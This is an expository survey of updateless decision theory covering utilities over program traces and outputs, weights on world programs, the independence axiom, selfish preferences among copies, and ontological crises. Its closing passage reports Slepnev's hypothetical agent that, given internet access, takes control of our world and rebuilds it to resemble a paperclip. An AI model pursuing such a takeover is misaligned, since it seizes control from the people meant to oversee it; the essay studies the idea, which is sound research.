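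Dai had also asked which universal computer should define the weights, and Kosoy answered that question instead. In Kosoy's view, one can treat only the product of weight and utility as meaningful, so choosing a different computer is like choosing a different utility function. Kosoy added that easily described places will still get a boost as long as utilities are computable. This does not explain why the agent should ignore the hidden seconds. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel still describe computations by their outputs, but also ask which of them the physical universe runs.

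Caring about hidden computation raises its own problem, because it requires a definition of a computational step. For example, a machine with built-in multiplication runs the program `return 6 * 7` in one step, while a machine that can only add might go through 7, 14, 21, 28 and 35 before reaching 42. A utility function that assigns higher utility to traces containing the number 21 gives this program different utilities on the two machines. Even on one machine, the text of a program may not determine its trace, because compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, often replace a calculation with a quicker one that has the same result.

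One participant in a discussion of McAllister's formalism found it unclear what an execution history is. A program that never stops has an infinite history, which must be described in finite terms, possibly in several ways. Whether two of these descriptions are equivalent can depend on assumptions about the agent.

Someone who favours trace utilities can answer that people care about features that ought to survive translation between machines, such as whether a simulated person is in pain, and not about an intermediate value of 21. This is reasonable, but it requires a way to recognise a person in the trace of any program on any machine. Slepnev turned to outputs to avoid that problem.

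Output utilities also depend on a choice of representation, though less severely. Kosoy's agent needs a code for writing Game of Life histories as bits. Kosoy argues that switching codes changes the weights by a factor of at most about $2^K$, where $K$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the translation between the codes. If the translation takes 10 bits, the factor is about 1,000. A reader objected that such factors are tolerable in prediction because evidence eventually corrects them, but no evidence can correct a utility function. A perverse code could make the agent care mainly about universes with some silly property. Kosoy agreed that the code matters but said it matters no more than the choice of universal computer.

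### When the trace includes the agent's own steps

G's execution history contains every step that S takes to choose a move, so a trace utility can depend on how S thinks as well as on what it returns. *Algorithm dependent problems with self modification* gives a human example. Its author would not want to *want* to kill people, even if God promised to step in before the desire showed outwardly. The post calls it fairly simple to extend a utility function to one's own brain, but Dai's decision rule cannot fully act on such a utility function. This limitation follows from the formulas in McAllister's note, though he does not discuss it.

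Suppose a win in the chess game is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and every 1,000 steps that S takes reduces utility by 0.001. S considers every legal move before it returns one, which takes 400,000 steps and reduces utility by 0.4. The rule then gives "Qg7" an expected utility of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and "Qb2" an expected utility of −1 − 0.4 = −1.4, so S correctly returns "Qg7". A lookup table could have returned the same move in ten steps, for a utility of almost 1, but the rule compares only outputs, so returning "Qg7" in fewer steps is not among its options.

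UDT1.1 has the same limitation. It compares mappings from inputs to outputs, and a slow search implements the same mapping as a lookup table that always returns the same moves.

If the mathematical intuition $M$ correctly implies that S examines every move whatever it returns, thinking lowers the utility of every move equally and does not affect the choice. If $M$ is wrong, the preference for less thinking can do harm. Suppose a third move leads to a position worth 0.7, and $M$ implies that S would return this move only after a very short search. The rule scores it at 0.7, ahead of 0.6 for "Qg7", so S returns it. But S has already taken its 400,000 steps, so the actual utility is 0.3. The formalism does not specify what thinking to assume behind an output that S does not in fact return.

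Wrapping G in another program does not help. The number the wrapper returns would depend on how S works, and Slepnev's algorithm is meant only for worlds that depend on what the agent returns.

One could refuse to count preferences about how S runs. In the discussion of *Towards a New Decision Theory*, one participant proposed treating an agent with a faulty decision procedure as an agent with unusual preferences. Another replied that this would make the word "preference" so loose that it could apply to ripples in a pond. If utility may depend on any detail of S's steps, any procedure, however bad, is the best one according to some utility function. This is a good reason not to infer an agent's preferences from the steps it happens to take, but a weaker objection to someone who wants S to think quickly, or to avoid simulating people in pain while it thinks.

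S can act on some of these preferences if its options include programs. UDT1.5 chooses a program to run next, and Dai had earlier suggested a version that regularly considers turning into a different program. In the chess game, S could then compare a quick search with a full one and count the steps of each as a consequence of choosing it. S still can't control the steps it takes to make that comparison, but its programmer can keep them few.

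A programmer comparing complete versions of S from outside can take all their steps into account. The giant lookup table that Dai imagined, for instance, would do almost no thinking when it received an input. An actual S can only approximate the table's answers, and it has to calculate to do so. Those calculations add steps to the trace that the agent may have preferences about.

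## Weights on programs as beliefs or as degrees of concern

An agent that cares about several programs needs a way to value each one's trace or output and to decide how much each program counts. In counterfactual mugging, Dai gave the heads and tails programs a weight of 0.5 each because a fair coin decides between them. Most lists of programs have no such chance event to set the weights. McAllister's specification of an agent includes a utility function $U$ on vectors of execution histories but no separate weights, so any weights must be implicit in $U$.

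### When the utility splits into a sum

Dai's condition in *Towards a New Decision Theory* is that the agent's preferences about one program be independent of what happens in the others. For two programs, this means that replacing history $a$ of P₁ with history $b$ changes the utility by the same amount whatever P₂ does:

$$U(b, c) - U(a, c) = U(b, d) - U(a, d)$$

for all histories $c$ and $d$ of P₂. If this holds, one can pick any pair of reference histories $r_1$ and $r_2$ and define

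$$f_1(E_1) = U(E_1, r_2), \qquad f_2(E_2) = U(r_1, E_2) - U(r_1, r_2).$$

Then $U(E_1, E_2) = f_1(E_1) + f_2(E_2)$, because moving P₁ from $r_1$ to $E_1$ adds the same amount for every history of P₂.

This gives one function for each program, but it does not divide the function into a weight and a utility. A contribution of 5 could be a weight of 0.5 times a utility of 10, or 0.25 times 20. Suppose S can return A, B or C, and the two programs start with equal weights:

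| Output | Utility in P₁ | Utility in P₂ | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | P₁'s weight halved, its utilities doubled | P₁'s weight halved only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| C | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Halving P₁'s weight changes the best output from A to C. If the utilities for P₁ are also doubled, every total stays the same, so the best output is still A, and the agent's other choices about these programs don't change either. The new weights, 0.25 and 0.5, add up to 0.75. Dividing both by 0.75 to make them add up to 1 multiplies every total by 4/3, which doesn't affect which output is best. So an agent that considers the two programs equally likely acts exactly like one that considers P₂ twice as likely as P₁ but whose utilities for P₁ are twice as large.

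Ordinary decision theory can usually distinguish these agents because it assumes that some prize, such as a dollar, is worth the same in every world. Dai makes this assumption in counterfactual mugging, so the 0.5 there has a definite meaning. It is much less clear what would count as the same prize in a chess program and in a program for the physical universe.

The probabilities from the mathematical intuition $M$ cannot generally be traded against utilities in this way. They vary with the output S is considering, and they have to sum to 1 for each output separately.

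### Utilities that do not split

Suppose an agent gets $x$ pieces of chocolate in P₁ and $y$ pieces in P₂. If it cares about the total, $U = x + y$, the two programs have equal weight. If it cares about the product, $U = xy$, an extra piece in P₁ adds 0 to $U$ when the agent gets no chocolate in P₂ and 3 when it gets three pieces there. The condition for splitting therefore fails, although the agent never prefers less chocolate in either program.

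One can still look for something like a probability near a particular result. At $x = 2$ and $y = 6$, another piece in P₁ adds 6 to the product and another piece in P₂ adds 2, so for small changes the agent acts as if P₁ had probability 3/4. At $x = 6$ and $y = 2$, it acts as if P₁ had probability 1/4. The program with less chocolate always looks more probable, so these numbers cannot be fixed beliefs about which program is the universe.

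Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, because $\log(xy) = \log x + \log y$. This sum ranks choices just as the product does if both amounts are positive and the agent knows what each choice leads to, but the rankings can differ when the agent is uncertain. Suppose one output gives two pieces in each program, while another gives either one piece in each or three in each, and $M$ assigns the two cases equal probability. The expected product is 4 for the safe output and ½ × 1 + ½ × 9 = 5 for the risky one. With base-2 logarithms, the expected sum is 2 for the safe output and about 1.58 for the risky one. An agent that cares about the product therefore cannot simply switch to logarithms.

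Slepnev's agent that wants to keep two quantities equal is a more extreme case. Its utility could be $U = -|p - s|$, where $p$ is the weight of the paperclip string and $s$ the weight of the staple string. At $p = 0.3$ and $s = 0.2$, raising $s$ slightly is good and raising $p$ slightly is bad, so $s$ would get a positive weight and $p$ a negative one. The signs switch when $s$ exceeds $p$. Probabilities cannot be negative, and no relabelling of the utilities will turn $U$ into a sum of separate terms for $p$ and $s$, because whether the agent wants to raise or lower $s$ depends on $p$. The only probabilities left here are the ones that come from $M$.

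### What the weights might mean

If the utility does split, one can ask what the weights stand for. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (Dai, 2009) considers four answers:

- Only one possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is. It then seems arbitrary which world gets to be real, and since most possible worlds are lifeless, we would have to be very lucky to be alive.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one I am in. Before I have observed anything, I have no reason to favour any world, but the weights cannot all be equal.
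- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is. People on LessWrong sometimes call this quantity "reality fluid". Nobody knows what would determine it.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much I care about each one.

Dai mainly objects that the weights are arbitrary. Weights held before any observation ought to express total ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains some information. The universal prior, for example, depends on a choice of universal computer. Dai argues that appealing to useful information that evolution built into our genes before we observed anything doesn't solve the problem, because we can trust this information only if evolution works roughly like Bayesian updating, and then evolution needs a prior too.

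Dai leans toward the fourth answer because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. It also suits updateless decision theory, since weights that never change are strange as beliefs but not as values. He admits that it adds another hard problem to those that philosophers already group under "values".

Kosoy remarks in the discussion of *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* that only the product of weight and utility has meaning, which makes the choice of computer less of a problem. Suppose a universe has a 10-bit program on one machine and needs 13 bits on another. Its weight is 8 times smaller on the second machine, but multiplying every utility in that universe by 8 restores the original preference. The factors needed for different universes all stay below a fixed limit, so a bounded utility function remains bounded.

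Dai was not convinced that the universal prior describes what anyone should care about. He thought it might only limit how much he *can* care about each universe, as a being of finite complexity. A rule for distributing concern that fits in a finite brain can exceed the universal weights by at most a constant factor, but it may fall far below them. On this view, two people could care about quite different universes without either being wrong about simplicity.

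A 2014 LessWrong dialogue takes the caring view further by dropping the notion of existence. One speaker hopes that some creatures in a Game of Life simulation will survive a crisis. The speaker keeps this hope after the other reports that the simulation has been cancelled, because the hope concerned the mathematical laws and not the computer. The hope weakens when the rules turn out to need millions of bits to describe. The other speaker asks how anyone could expect to see an orderly world on this view. The first answers that actions matter more in the simple cases, so it makes sense to prepare for those, and wonders how this differs from expecting them.

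The readings also differ in how they describe an agent that has just paid Omega $100 after the coin landed heads. A LessWrong contributor distinguished three possibilities. The agent may regard both coin results as equally real and see itself as acting in both. It may think that only heads is actual but still care about the merely possible world in which Omega pays $10,000. Or it may care about neither the other world nor the money, and want only to perform the act that scores highest under a fixed rule its builders gave it. On this last reading, which the contributor preferred, the weights are just numbers in the rule, and the agent is a deontologist, judging acts by whether they are right rather than by their consequences.

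On the deontologist reading, Omega cannot really mug the agent, because a true mugging would have to take away utility and the agent gets all the utility it can by following the rule. Critics replied that the same story fits any agent. A machine that always takes the first option on a list could be said to care only about taking first options. The objection is fair if the reading is meant to explain why paying is right, but its author offered it only as a way to imagine what such an agent might be thinking, and only for utilities that split into a weighted sum.

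### Whether concern can be mistaken

A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* objected that if weights are a matter of caring, a creationist and an atheist differ only in taste. Why not adopt a "wishful thinking" prior that puts all the weight on worlds where everything turns out well?

Dai replied that people do not pick their weights for comfort, just as they do not change their utility functions to give everything infinite utility. He said they care about worlds in which things go badly and want to improve them. As a test, he asked whether you would put all your money into lottery tickets if someone gave you a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real. If not, you probably already care more about simple worlds. The commenter conceded that this was a good point but still thought that memories mattered, because wishing had never worked and this seemed to be evidence about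 which world was real.

An updateless agent can respond to that evidence without changing its weights, as in the urn problem. If wishes come true in P₁ and fail in P₂, an agent that has seen a wish fail does whatever is best in P₂, even if P₁ has 99% of the weight. The exception is when something in P₁ depends on how the agent would respond to a failure.

Evidence so far cannot distinguish between two programs that have given S the same inputs. Suppose the sun rises tomorrow in P₁ but not in P₂. An agent with 99% of its concern on P₂ will prepare for darkness, however many sunrises it remembers. A Bayesian who started with the same weights as beliefs would do the same, because both programs predicted the past equally well. If the sun does rise, the Bayesian was confident of something false, but the agent that only cared more about P₂ need not admit any error.

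Another critic thought that this made the caring view too easy to defend. In a large enough universe, some copies of you live in a solar system with a teapot orbiting between Mars and Jupiter. Someone who believes in the teapot could escape refutation by caring more about those copies. The view's defender granted that no objective principle rules this out, and compared the case to a disagreement about whether killing is wrong. The same critic imagined physicists who make different predictions about a giant particle collider because they weight simplicity differently. The experiment would not settle their dispute, because the losing side could say it had turned out to be in one of the worlds it cared less about. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the weights as scientific beliefs.

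Reflection can still correct a proposed set of weights. Another LessWrong writer, who found the caring view plausible, considered a world that is simple apart from one absurd event, such as purple pumpkins falling from the sky. If describing the exception takes 100 bits, the universal prior gives this world about $10^{30}$ times less weight than the same world without the pumpkins. The writer cared less about it, but not $10^{30}$ times less. Anyone who shares this reaction has a reason to think the universal prior misdescribes how much they care about such worlds.

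### Independence and the ranking of policies

Expected utility theory relies on the axiom of independence. Under this axiom, for any outcomes A, B and C and any probability $p$ above 0, you prefer A to B exactly when you prefer "A with probability $p$, otherwise C" to "B with probability $p$, otherwise C". Dai (2009), in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, explains why this seems reasonable when only one possible world is real. If A or B happens, C does not, so C should not affect which of them you prefer.

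The argument fails if A and C both happen. In Dai's example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to receive a vaccine that works. If exactly one vaccine works and you have no idea which, buttons A and B each succeed half the time, while button C always succeeds. But you can't assign a utility to "I receive vaccine A" alone, because its value depends on what the other person receives. You can assign utilities to what happens to both of you together, but then the probability of being the original doesn't affect the decision.

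Nesov replied that independence is only an approximation for every kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can trade, as in Dai's bargain over paperclips and staples. Another participant objected that anyone whose possible futures interact has described them wrongly. Counterfactual mugging gives this objection some support. Independence seems to fail for single acts, because the value of paying after heads depends on what Omega does after tails, but when the options are whole policies, the value of each is an ordinary expected utility.

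The case of chocolate in two programs is different, because $U = xy$ can't be written as a sum of one term per program, even when the options are policies. The agent can still maximize the expectation of $U$ under $M$, and so satisfy independence for gambles about logical facts, but it cannot treat the programs as the branches of a gamble.

A more radical objection is that an agent that ranks policies need not maximize expected utility. If it knows what each policy leads to, it only needs an order, and any numbers that preserve the order will do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard argument for expected utility starts from consistent preferences among gambles with every possible mixture of probabilities. An updateless agent never changes its prior, so it is unclear why it should need preferences about gambles under other priors. Logical uncertainty does make the agent compare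 gambles, and for that case Dai assumed expected utility as a placeholder. In 2026 he wrote that, as far as he knew, the problem was still open.

The usual objection to violating independence is that others can exploit an agent that does so. Suppose an agent slightly prefers tea to coffee but also wants different drinks after heads and after tails. It is currently due to get tea either way, so before the toss it pays a cent to switch the heads drink to coffee. If the coin lands heads and the agent then stops considering the tails program, it pays another cent to switch back to tea, and has spent two cents to return to the original plan. An updateless agent still considers the tails program, so it keeps the coffee and doesn't pay the second cent.

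*On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that giving up the axiom therefore need not make an agent irrational or exploitable. It adds that the most reflectively stable agents, those least inclined to change how they decide, may violate it. The drinks example supports only the first, weaker claim, because an updateless agent that uses an ordinary weighted sum also sticks to its plan and satisfies independence when it ranks policies.

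## Preferences about oneself and one's copies

A single program can call S in several places. An agent that cares about what happens to itself therefore has to decide how much weight to give each call, as well as each program. Dai's utility function doesn't determine this, because an execution history records every call to S but doesn't mark any of them as "me".

Indexical words, such as "I" and "now", refer to different things depending on who says them and when. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, gives the example of two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong". If they live in different countries, the same words give them different aims, which becomes obvious when each replaces "my country" with the country's name.

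Philosophers disagree about whether such replacements lose anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Self-Consciousness* discusses François, who ducks to avoid a bullet. One explanation cites his belief "I am about to be shot", and another cites his belief that François is about to be shot. Some philosophers consider the second explanation incomplete, while Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the arguments for that view. A utility function over programs can use only the second kind of description. The name causes little trouble if there is one François, but it doesn't single anyone out if there are two exact copies of him.

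### Rewriting "my experiences"

Suppose an agent wants to see a green light. Its input records what it sees, so this becomes a preference about the places where a program calls S with an input that records green. Let $v_i$ be 1 if the input at place $i$ records a green light and 0 otherwise. If there is only one place, $v_1$ can serve as the utility. If there are $n$ places, the agent has to combine $v_1, \dots, v_n$ into one number, for example by adding them, averaging them or taking the highest.

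These rules can favour different choices. Suppose S can return A, B or C, and each leads to a different number of copies with different amounts of money:

| Output | What the copies get | Sum | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 5 and 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 9 and 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 9 |

An agent returns B if it adds, A if it averages, and C if it takes the best. In Dai's vaccine example, from *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, the goal is for at least one of two people to be immune, which amounts to taking the best. Kosoy has considered the same rule for people, as one way to reconcile human values with infra-Bayesian physicalism, but dislikes it.

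The agent also has to decide what counts as a place. Dai's inputs contain all of the agent's memories, so a green light seen at noon appears in every later input. An agent that adds up all the calls would count that light again each time it acted, unless it counted only what was new in each input. The agent must also decide whether to include places where a program calls different code that gives the same answers as S.

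People face a further difficulty because they do not know their own source code and so cannot search a program for it. Dai lists this among the theory's open problems in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023). In the discussion of that post, Kosoy suggests that people may unconsciously have something like access to their source code, since they seem to have an intuitive notion of which minds count as "you".

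### Armstrong's ticket

Armstrong shows how much can depend on the rule for combining copies. A machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person on heads or two identical people on tails, in separate rooms. Each person can pay $x$ pounds for a ticket that returns £1 if the coin landed tails. Nobody knows how the coin landed or how many people there are. As a program that returns a list of gains, this is

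```
def W(coin):
    if coin == "heads":
        return [gain(S("offer"), "heads")]
    return [gain(S("offer"), "tails"), gain(S("offer"), "tails")]
```

Someone who buys a ticket gains $-x$ on heads and $1-x$ on tails. Every call to S has the same input, so on tails either both people buy or neither does. If the agent cares about the total, the expected utility of buying is

$$\tfrac12(-x) + \tfrac12 \cdot 2(1-x) = 1 - \tfrac32 x,$$

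which is positive if the ticket costs less than 2/3 of a pound. If the agent cares about the average, the expected utility is

$$\tfrac12(-x) + \tfrac12(1-x) = \tfrac12 - x,$$

so the agent buys only below 1/2. At 60p, buying gains an expected 10p in total but loses an expected 10p on average. Taking the best gives the same answer as averaging here, because both people on tails gain the same amount.

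The more familiar approach starts with the probability of tails, given that one exists. Under the self-indication assumption, people reason as if they were randomly selected from all possible observers. Two of the three possible people here exist on tails, so tails has probability 2/3. Under the self-sampling assumption, they reason as if they were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist, so tails keeps its probability of 1/2.

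Neither probability is enough to set a price. Someone who gives tails probability 2/3 and considers only their own purchase will pay up to 2/3 of a pound. But suppose they also count the other person's purchase, since the two will decide alike. Buying is then worth

$$\tfrac23 \cdot 2(1-x) - \tfrac13 x = \tfrac43 - \tfrac53 x,$$

and they will pay up to 80p. Someone who counts both purchases but gives tails probability 1/2 will pay up to 2/3, the same as the person who gives it 2/3 and counts one. As Armstrong points out, one therefore cannot work out people's probabilities from their bets without knowing how they treat linked decisions. His calculation uses only the coin's original probability and the utility function, with no rule for updating on one's own existence.

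The people in this example have no earlier self who could have made a plan for them. Armstrong therefore assumes that they should choose as they would if the machine had copied them from someone who had made such a plan. An updateless agent already evaluates its policy by the original weights, so it doesn't need this assumption.

### Whom to include in the average

An agent that averages must also decide whose welfare to include. Suppose it cares equally about $k$ other people who exist however the coin lands and have no part in the bet. On tails, the two buyers' gain is spread over $k+2$ people, and on heads the one buyer's loss is spread over $k+1$. Buying is worthwhile if

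$$\frac{2(1-x)}{k+2} > \frac{x}{k+1}, \quad\text{or}\quad x < \frac{2(k+1)}{3k+4}.$$

| Other people | Highest price |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.571 |
| 10 | 0.647 |
| 100 | 0.664 |

In a large population, the agent will pay almost as much as one that cares about the total. Armstrong compares this to a known problem with the self-sampling assumption, which is that the probability depends on which observers one counts as possible selves.

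Averaging over only the copies that have received the same input causes a different problem. Suppose someone tosses a coin that 100 subjects cannot see, tells 99 of them how it landed and tells the other one the opposite. You hear "heads" and can pay £$x$ for a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed heads. The average over everyone who hears "heads" is $1-x$ if the coin landed heads and $-x$ if it landed tails, so you would pay at most 50p. The average ignores the fact that 99 people hear "heads" if the coin landed heads and only one does if it landed tails. The sum over the same people is $99(1-x)$ or $-x$, which gives the sensible price of 99p. An average over all 100 subjects gives the same price, because the number of subjects doesn't depend on the coin.

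### What a selfish copy wants

Selfish people care about neither the total nor the average. To see what they might want instead, Armstrong names the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, who are identical apart from their names. If the coin lands heads, either of them is equally likely to be the one who exists. Sleeping Beauty might care only about her own body, which Armstrong calls physical selfishness. Or she might also care about whoever has her psychology in a world where she herself does not exist, which he calls psychological selfishness. These give her different utilities if everyone buys a ticket:

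| World | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | $-x$ | $-x$ |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | $-x$ |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | $1-x$ | $1-x$ |

The expected utility is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac34 x$ for physical selfishness and $\tfrac12 - x$ for psychological selfishness. The highest prices are again 2/3 and 1/2, although neither version of Sleeping Beauty cares about Snow White when both exist.

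A 2014 forum post, *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, puts a gnome in each room to advise any human there. If the humans all care about the same total or average, the gnomes can too, and it doesn't matter which gnome is in which room. If the humans are selfish, one must first decide what each gnome should care about. A gnome that cares only about the human in its own room recommends buying at prices below 2/3, because on heads its room is empty half the time. This matches the calculation for physical selfishness, but choosing such a gnome already assumes that the human does not care about a twin in the other room.

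Both kinds of selfishness lead to the same behaviour in ordinary life, where nobody has a copy, so it is unclear what evidence could show which kind a person has. Armstrong prefers to start from people's preferences and infer what each person counts as the same self. This approach makes selfish preferences usable in updateless decision theory, but only after someone has specified them for every possible world, including worlds where the person does not exist.

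### Values that change when the agent learns who it is

Copies can also want different things from the same world. In the discussion of *Where do selfish values come from?* (Dai, 2011), Dai imagines an egoist who is about to be copied. One of the two resulting people will choose between one unit of pleasure for themselves and two for the other. A version with larger numbers lets the chooser keep 10 or let the other have 15:

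```
def C():
    if S("chooser") == "keep":
        return (10, 0)
    return (0, 15)
```

Keeping gives the chooser 10 and the other copy 0, while letting go gives the chooser 0 and the other copy 15. Before the copying, the egoist has an even chance of becoming either one, so keeping is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 and letting go is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 15 = 7.5. The egoist therefore wants the chooser to let go. After the copying, the chooser compares 10 with 0 and wants to keep. An egoist who could rewrite their own values before the copying would therefore do so.

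An updateless agent has no such conflict, because a single utility function ranks the results throughout. If the function adds the two numbers, the agent prefers 15 to 10 and gives up the 10. If the function counts only the first number, the agent keeps the 10. This differs from ordinary selfishness because the other copy, which also runs S and has the same utility function, wants the chooser to have the money too. It would give up all its own money to get the chooser one more unit.

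An ordinary egoist's utility function would need a second argument, $U(E, i)$, where $E$ is the execution history and $i$ identifies which copy is "me". The copy making the choice would then value the first number, and the other copy would value the second. People seem to have indexical values like these, but Dai's utility function takes only $E$. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he concludes that the theory only "solves" the inconsistency of indexical values by assuming, through the type of its utility function, that the agent has none.

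Dai's earlier post had described three ways to design a selfish agent:

- The agent can value its own perceptions, as AIXI does.
- It can have a fixed utility function over the world that includes a detailed description of the agent.
- It can start out caring about everyone and, after each observation, stop caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

Agents with the first and third designs refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, because once they have seen heads they no longer care about the balance after tails. The second design is consistent, but people are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains.

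One participant replied that the brain needs only a pointer. A number stored in a computer's memory can pick out a position in a file without describing what is there, as long as the number stays on that computer. This explains how a person without a copy can be selfish. But if someone duplicates the whole computer, the same number picks out a position in a different file on each machine. Two copies of a person would likewise each point to themselves, so their preferences would diverge again.

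### Whether reflection should remove selfishness

Kosoy regards the egoist's conflict as a failure of rationality, because it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about one's copies. Kosoy compares the conflict to hyperbolic discounting, in which someone may prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days, but prefer the £100 once the thirtieth day arrives. Kosoy expects rational agents to settle such disagreements between their earlier and later selves by internal negotiation. Even the infra-Bayesian physicalist agents that care only about their own observations value all their copies equally.

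This is a strong argument for anyone who can still make the commitment, since 7.5 is more than 5. It is weaker for a chooser who has just woken up without having made one. That chooser can already take the 10, and the other copy has nothing to offer in return. Kosoy can call keeping the money irrational only by giving the earlier self's preferences priority over the chooser's, which is the point in dispute.

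Another participant in the discussion objected that non-indexical values are also inconsistent if the agent updates. Counterfactual mugging supports this, because an agent that updates refuses to pay even if it cares only about the total. But updating does not fully explain the inconsistency, because in the example with 10 and 15, an agent that cares about the total lets go both before and after the copying, whether or not it updates.

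Someone else proposed that copies should follow the interests of the original. If Omega predicts people by simulating them, a simulated person would help the real one. This preserves a kind of selfishness, but the chooser would have to know which copy is the original, and a copying process might not leave an original. The proposal also lets the original keep the 10, while the new copy would have to give up its 10 so that the original gets 15.

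Dai does not say that selfish people should become altruists. He thinks that an agent of his third design would freeze its current values, but that a human might decide that changing values in response to observations was a mistake and rewind them. The result depends on which moment's values are kept. An egoist who freezes their values just before the copying still cares about both successors and gives up the 10, while one who freezes them just afterwards, as the chooser, keeps it. Rewinding to before the first observation leaves an agent that cares about everyone. Dai adds that people might even keep a decision theory they consider irrational, because they value having one that is not too alien.

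## Where the list of world programs comes from

Someone has to decide which programs an agent in an unknown universe should care about, and how to recognise money, people or paperclips in each of them, because the agent isn't given a short program with a variable for its money or score.

### Candidate theories of physics

Dai's list in *Towards a New Decision Theory* has to cover every program that our universe might be. Suppose the first program tracks atoms. A designer could define a paperclip as a particular arrangement of iron atoms and write a utility function that counts such arrangements. The second program may track quantum fields and contain nothing that corresponds neatly to an atom, so the designer would need a new definition and a new utility function.

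An agent that revises its picture of the world has the same problem, which de Blanc (2011) calls an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep some region at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, but atoms are not clearly defined objects in quantum physics. Once the agent switches to quantum physics, it is no longer obvious how it should evaluate a state of the world.

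De Blanc translates the utility function with a map $\varphi$ from the new model to the old one. For each state $s$ of the new model, $\varphi$ assigns a probability to each state $o$ of the old model. The utility of $s$ is then the average

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_o \varphi(o \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(o).$$

He suggests that a programmer write a utility function for one comprehensible model and have a procedure translate it to all the others before the agent starts running. The procedure would fill in the rest of Dai's list from that one handwritten entry.

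To find $\varphi$, de Blanc considers models with finitely many hidden states. At each step, a model receives an action as input, moves to a new state and produces a sensor reading. With a good map, either model can be used in place of the other. Translating a state of the new model into the old one, applying an action there and translating the result back should give the same prediction as applying the action in the new model. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. A computer search adjusts $\varphi$ and a second map in the opposite direction to minimize the total mismatch.

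De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map from ten searches, along with the translated utilities for de Blanc's goal of standing at the right end and for a different goal of standing one square to the left of that end.

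| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is one square from the right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's goal stays the same in the new model. Under the other goal, the middle square gets half the utility, even though it is two squares from the end, because the old model has no separate state for it.

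De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. The method also assumes that both models have the same actions and sensor readings. A physics program on Dai's list does not label any particles as the agent's sensors, so someone would have to find the agent in the program before comparing the program with another model. The designer still has to supply the first model, its utility function and the list of candidate programs.

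### Every mathematical structure

The list may be incomplete. One LessWrong reader asked what would happen if a designer described the world in terms of quarks and leptons and physicists then found that these consist of smaller particles. The reply was that Dai's default setting already includes both kinds of universe, along with every other consistent one.

That default is physicist Max Tegmark's Level IV multiverse, in which every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. In *The Mathematical Universe*, Tegmark (2007) assumes that there is a physical reality completely independent of humans. He argues that, under a broad enough definition of mathematics, our physical world must then be an abstract mathematical structure.

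Dai recommends the default without assuming that Tegmark's hypothesis is true, because nobody can rule it out and because people may have direct preferences about mathematical structures, in which case it doesn't matter whether the structures exist physically.

Many mathematical structures are not programs and have no execution history. Dai therefore suggests an ordering or a utility function over conjunctions of sentences in a formal set theory. A conjunction joins sentences with "and". Using the chess program G and the prisoner's dilemma program T, for example, an agent might have these preferences:

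| Conjunction | Utility |
|---|---|
| G returns 1 and T returns 1,000,000 | 5 |
| G returns 1 and T returns 1,000 | 2 |
| G returns −1 and T returns 1,000,000 | 3 |
| G returns −1 and T returns 1,000 | 0 |

Exactly one of these is true, depending on what S returns. The agent can "optimize" only the parts of mathematics that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason or form intuitions about. For example, it may care whether 7 is prime, but 7 is prime whatever S returns.

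The designer of such an agent doesn't have to guess the laws of physics, but the utility function becomes much harder to write. Thirty independent sentences have more than a billion combinations of truth values, so the designer needs a rule instead of a table. The rule should give equivalent conjunctions the same utility, but no algorithm can decide for every pair of set-theoretic sentences whether they are equivalent. The language of set theory also has only one basic relation, set membership, and the designer would have to use it to define a paperclip and the universes that might contain one. In the discussion of *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* some years later, Dai said he did not know how to make an updateless agent care about all possible mathematical structures.

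### Raising the weight of a string

In *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT*, Slepnev proposes that an agent raise a paperclip string's weight under the universal prior, which avoids describing any world. Slepnev expects an agent with an internet connection to find our world among the programs, notice that it is running there, and take control. It would then rebuild the world to look like a paperclip "from as many points of view as possible".

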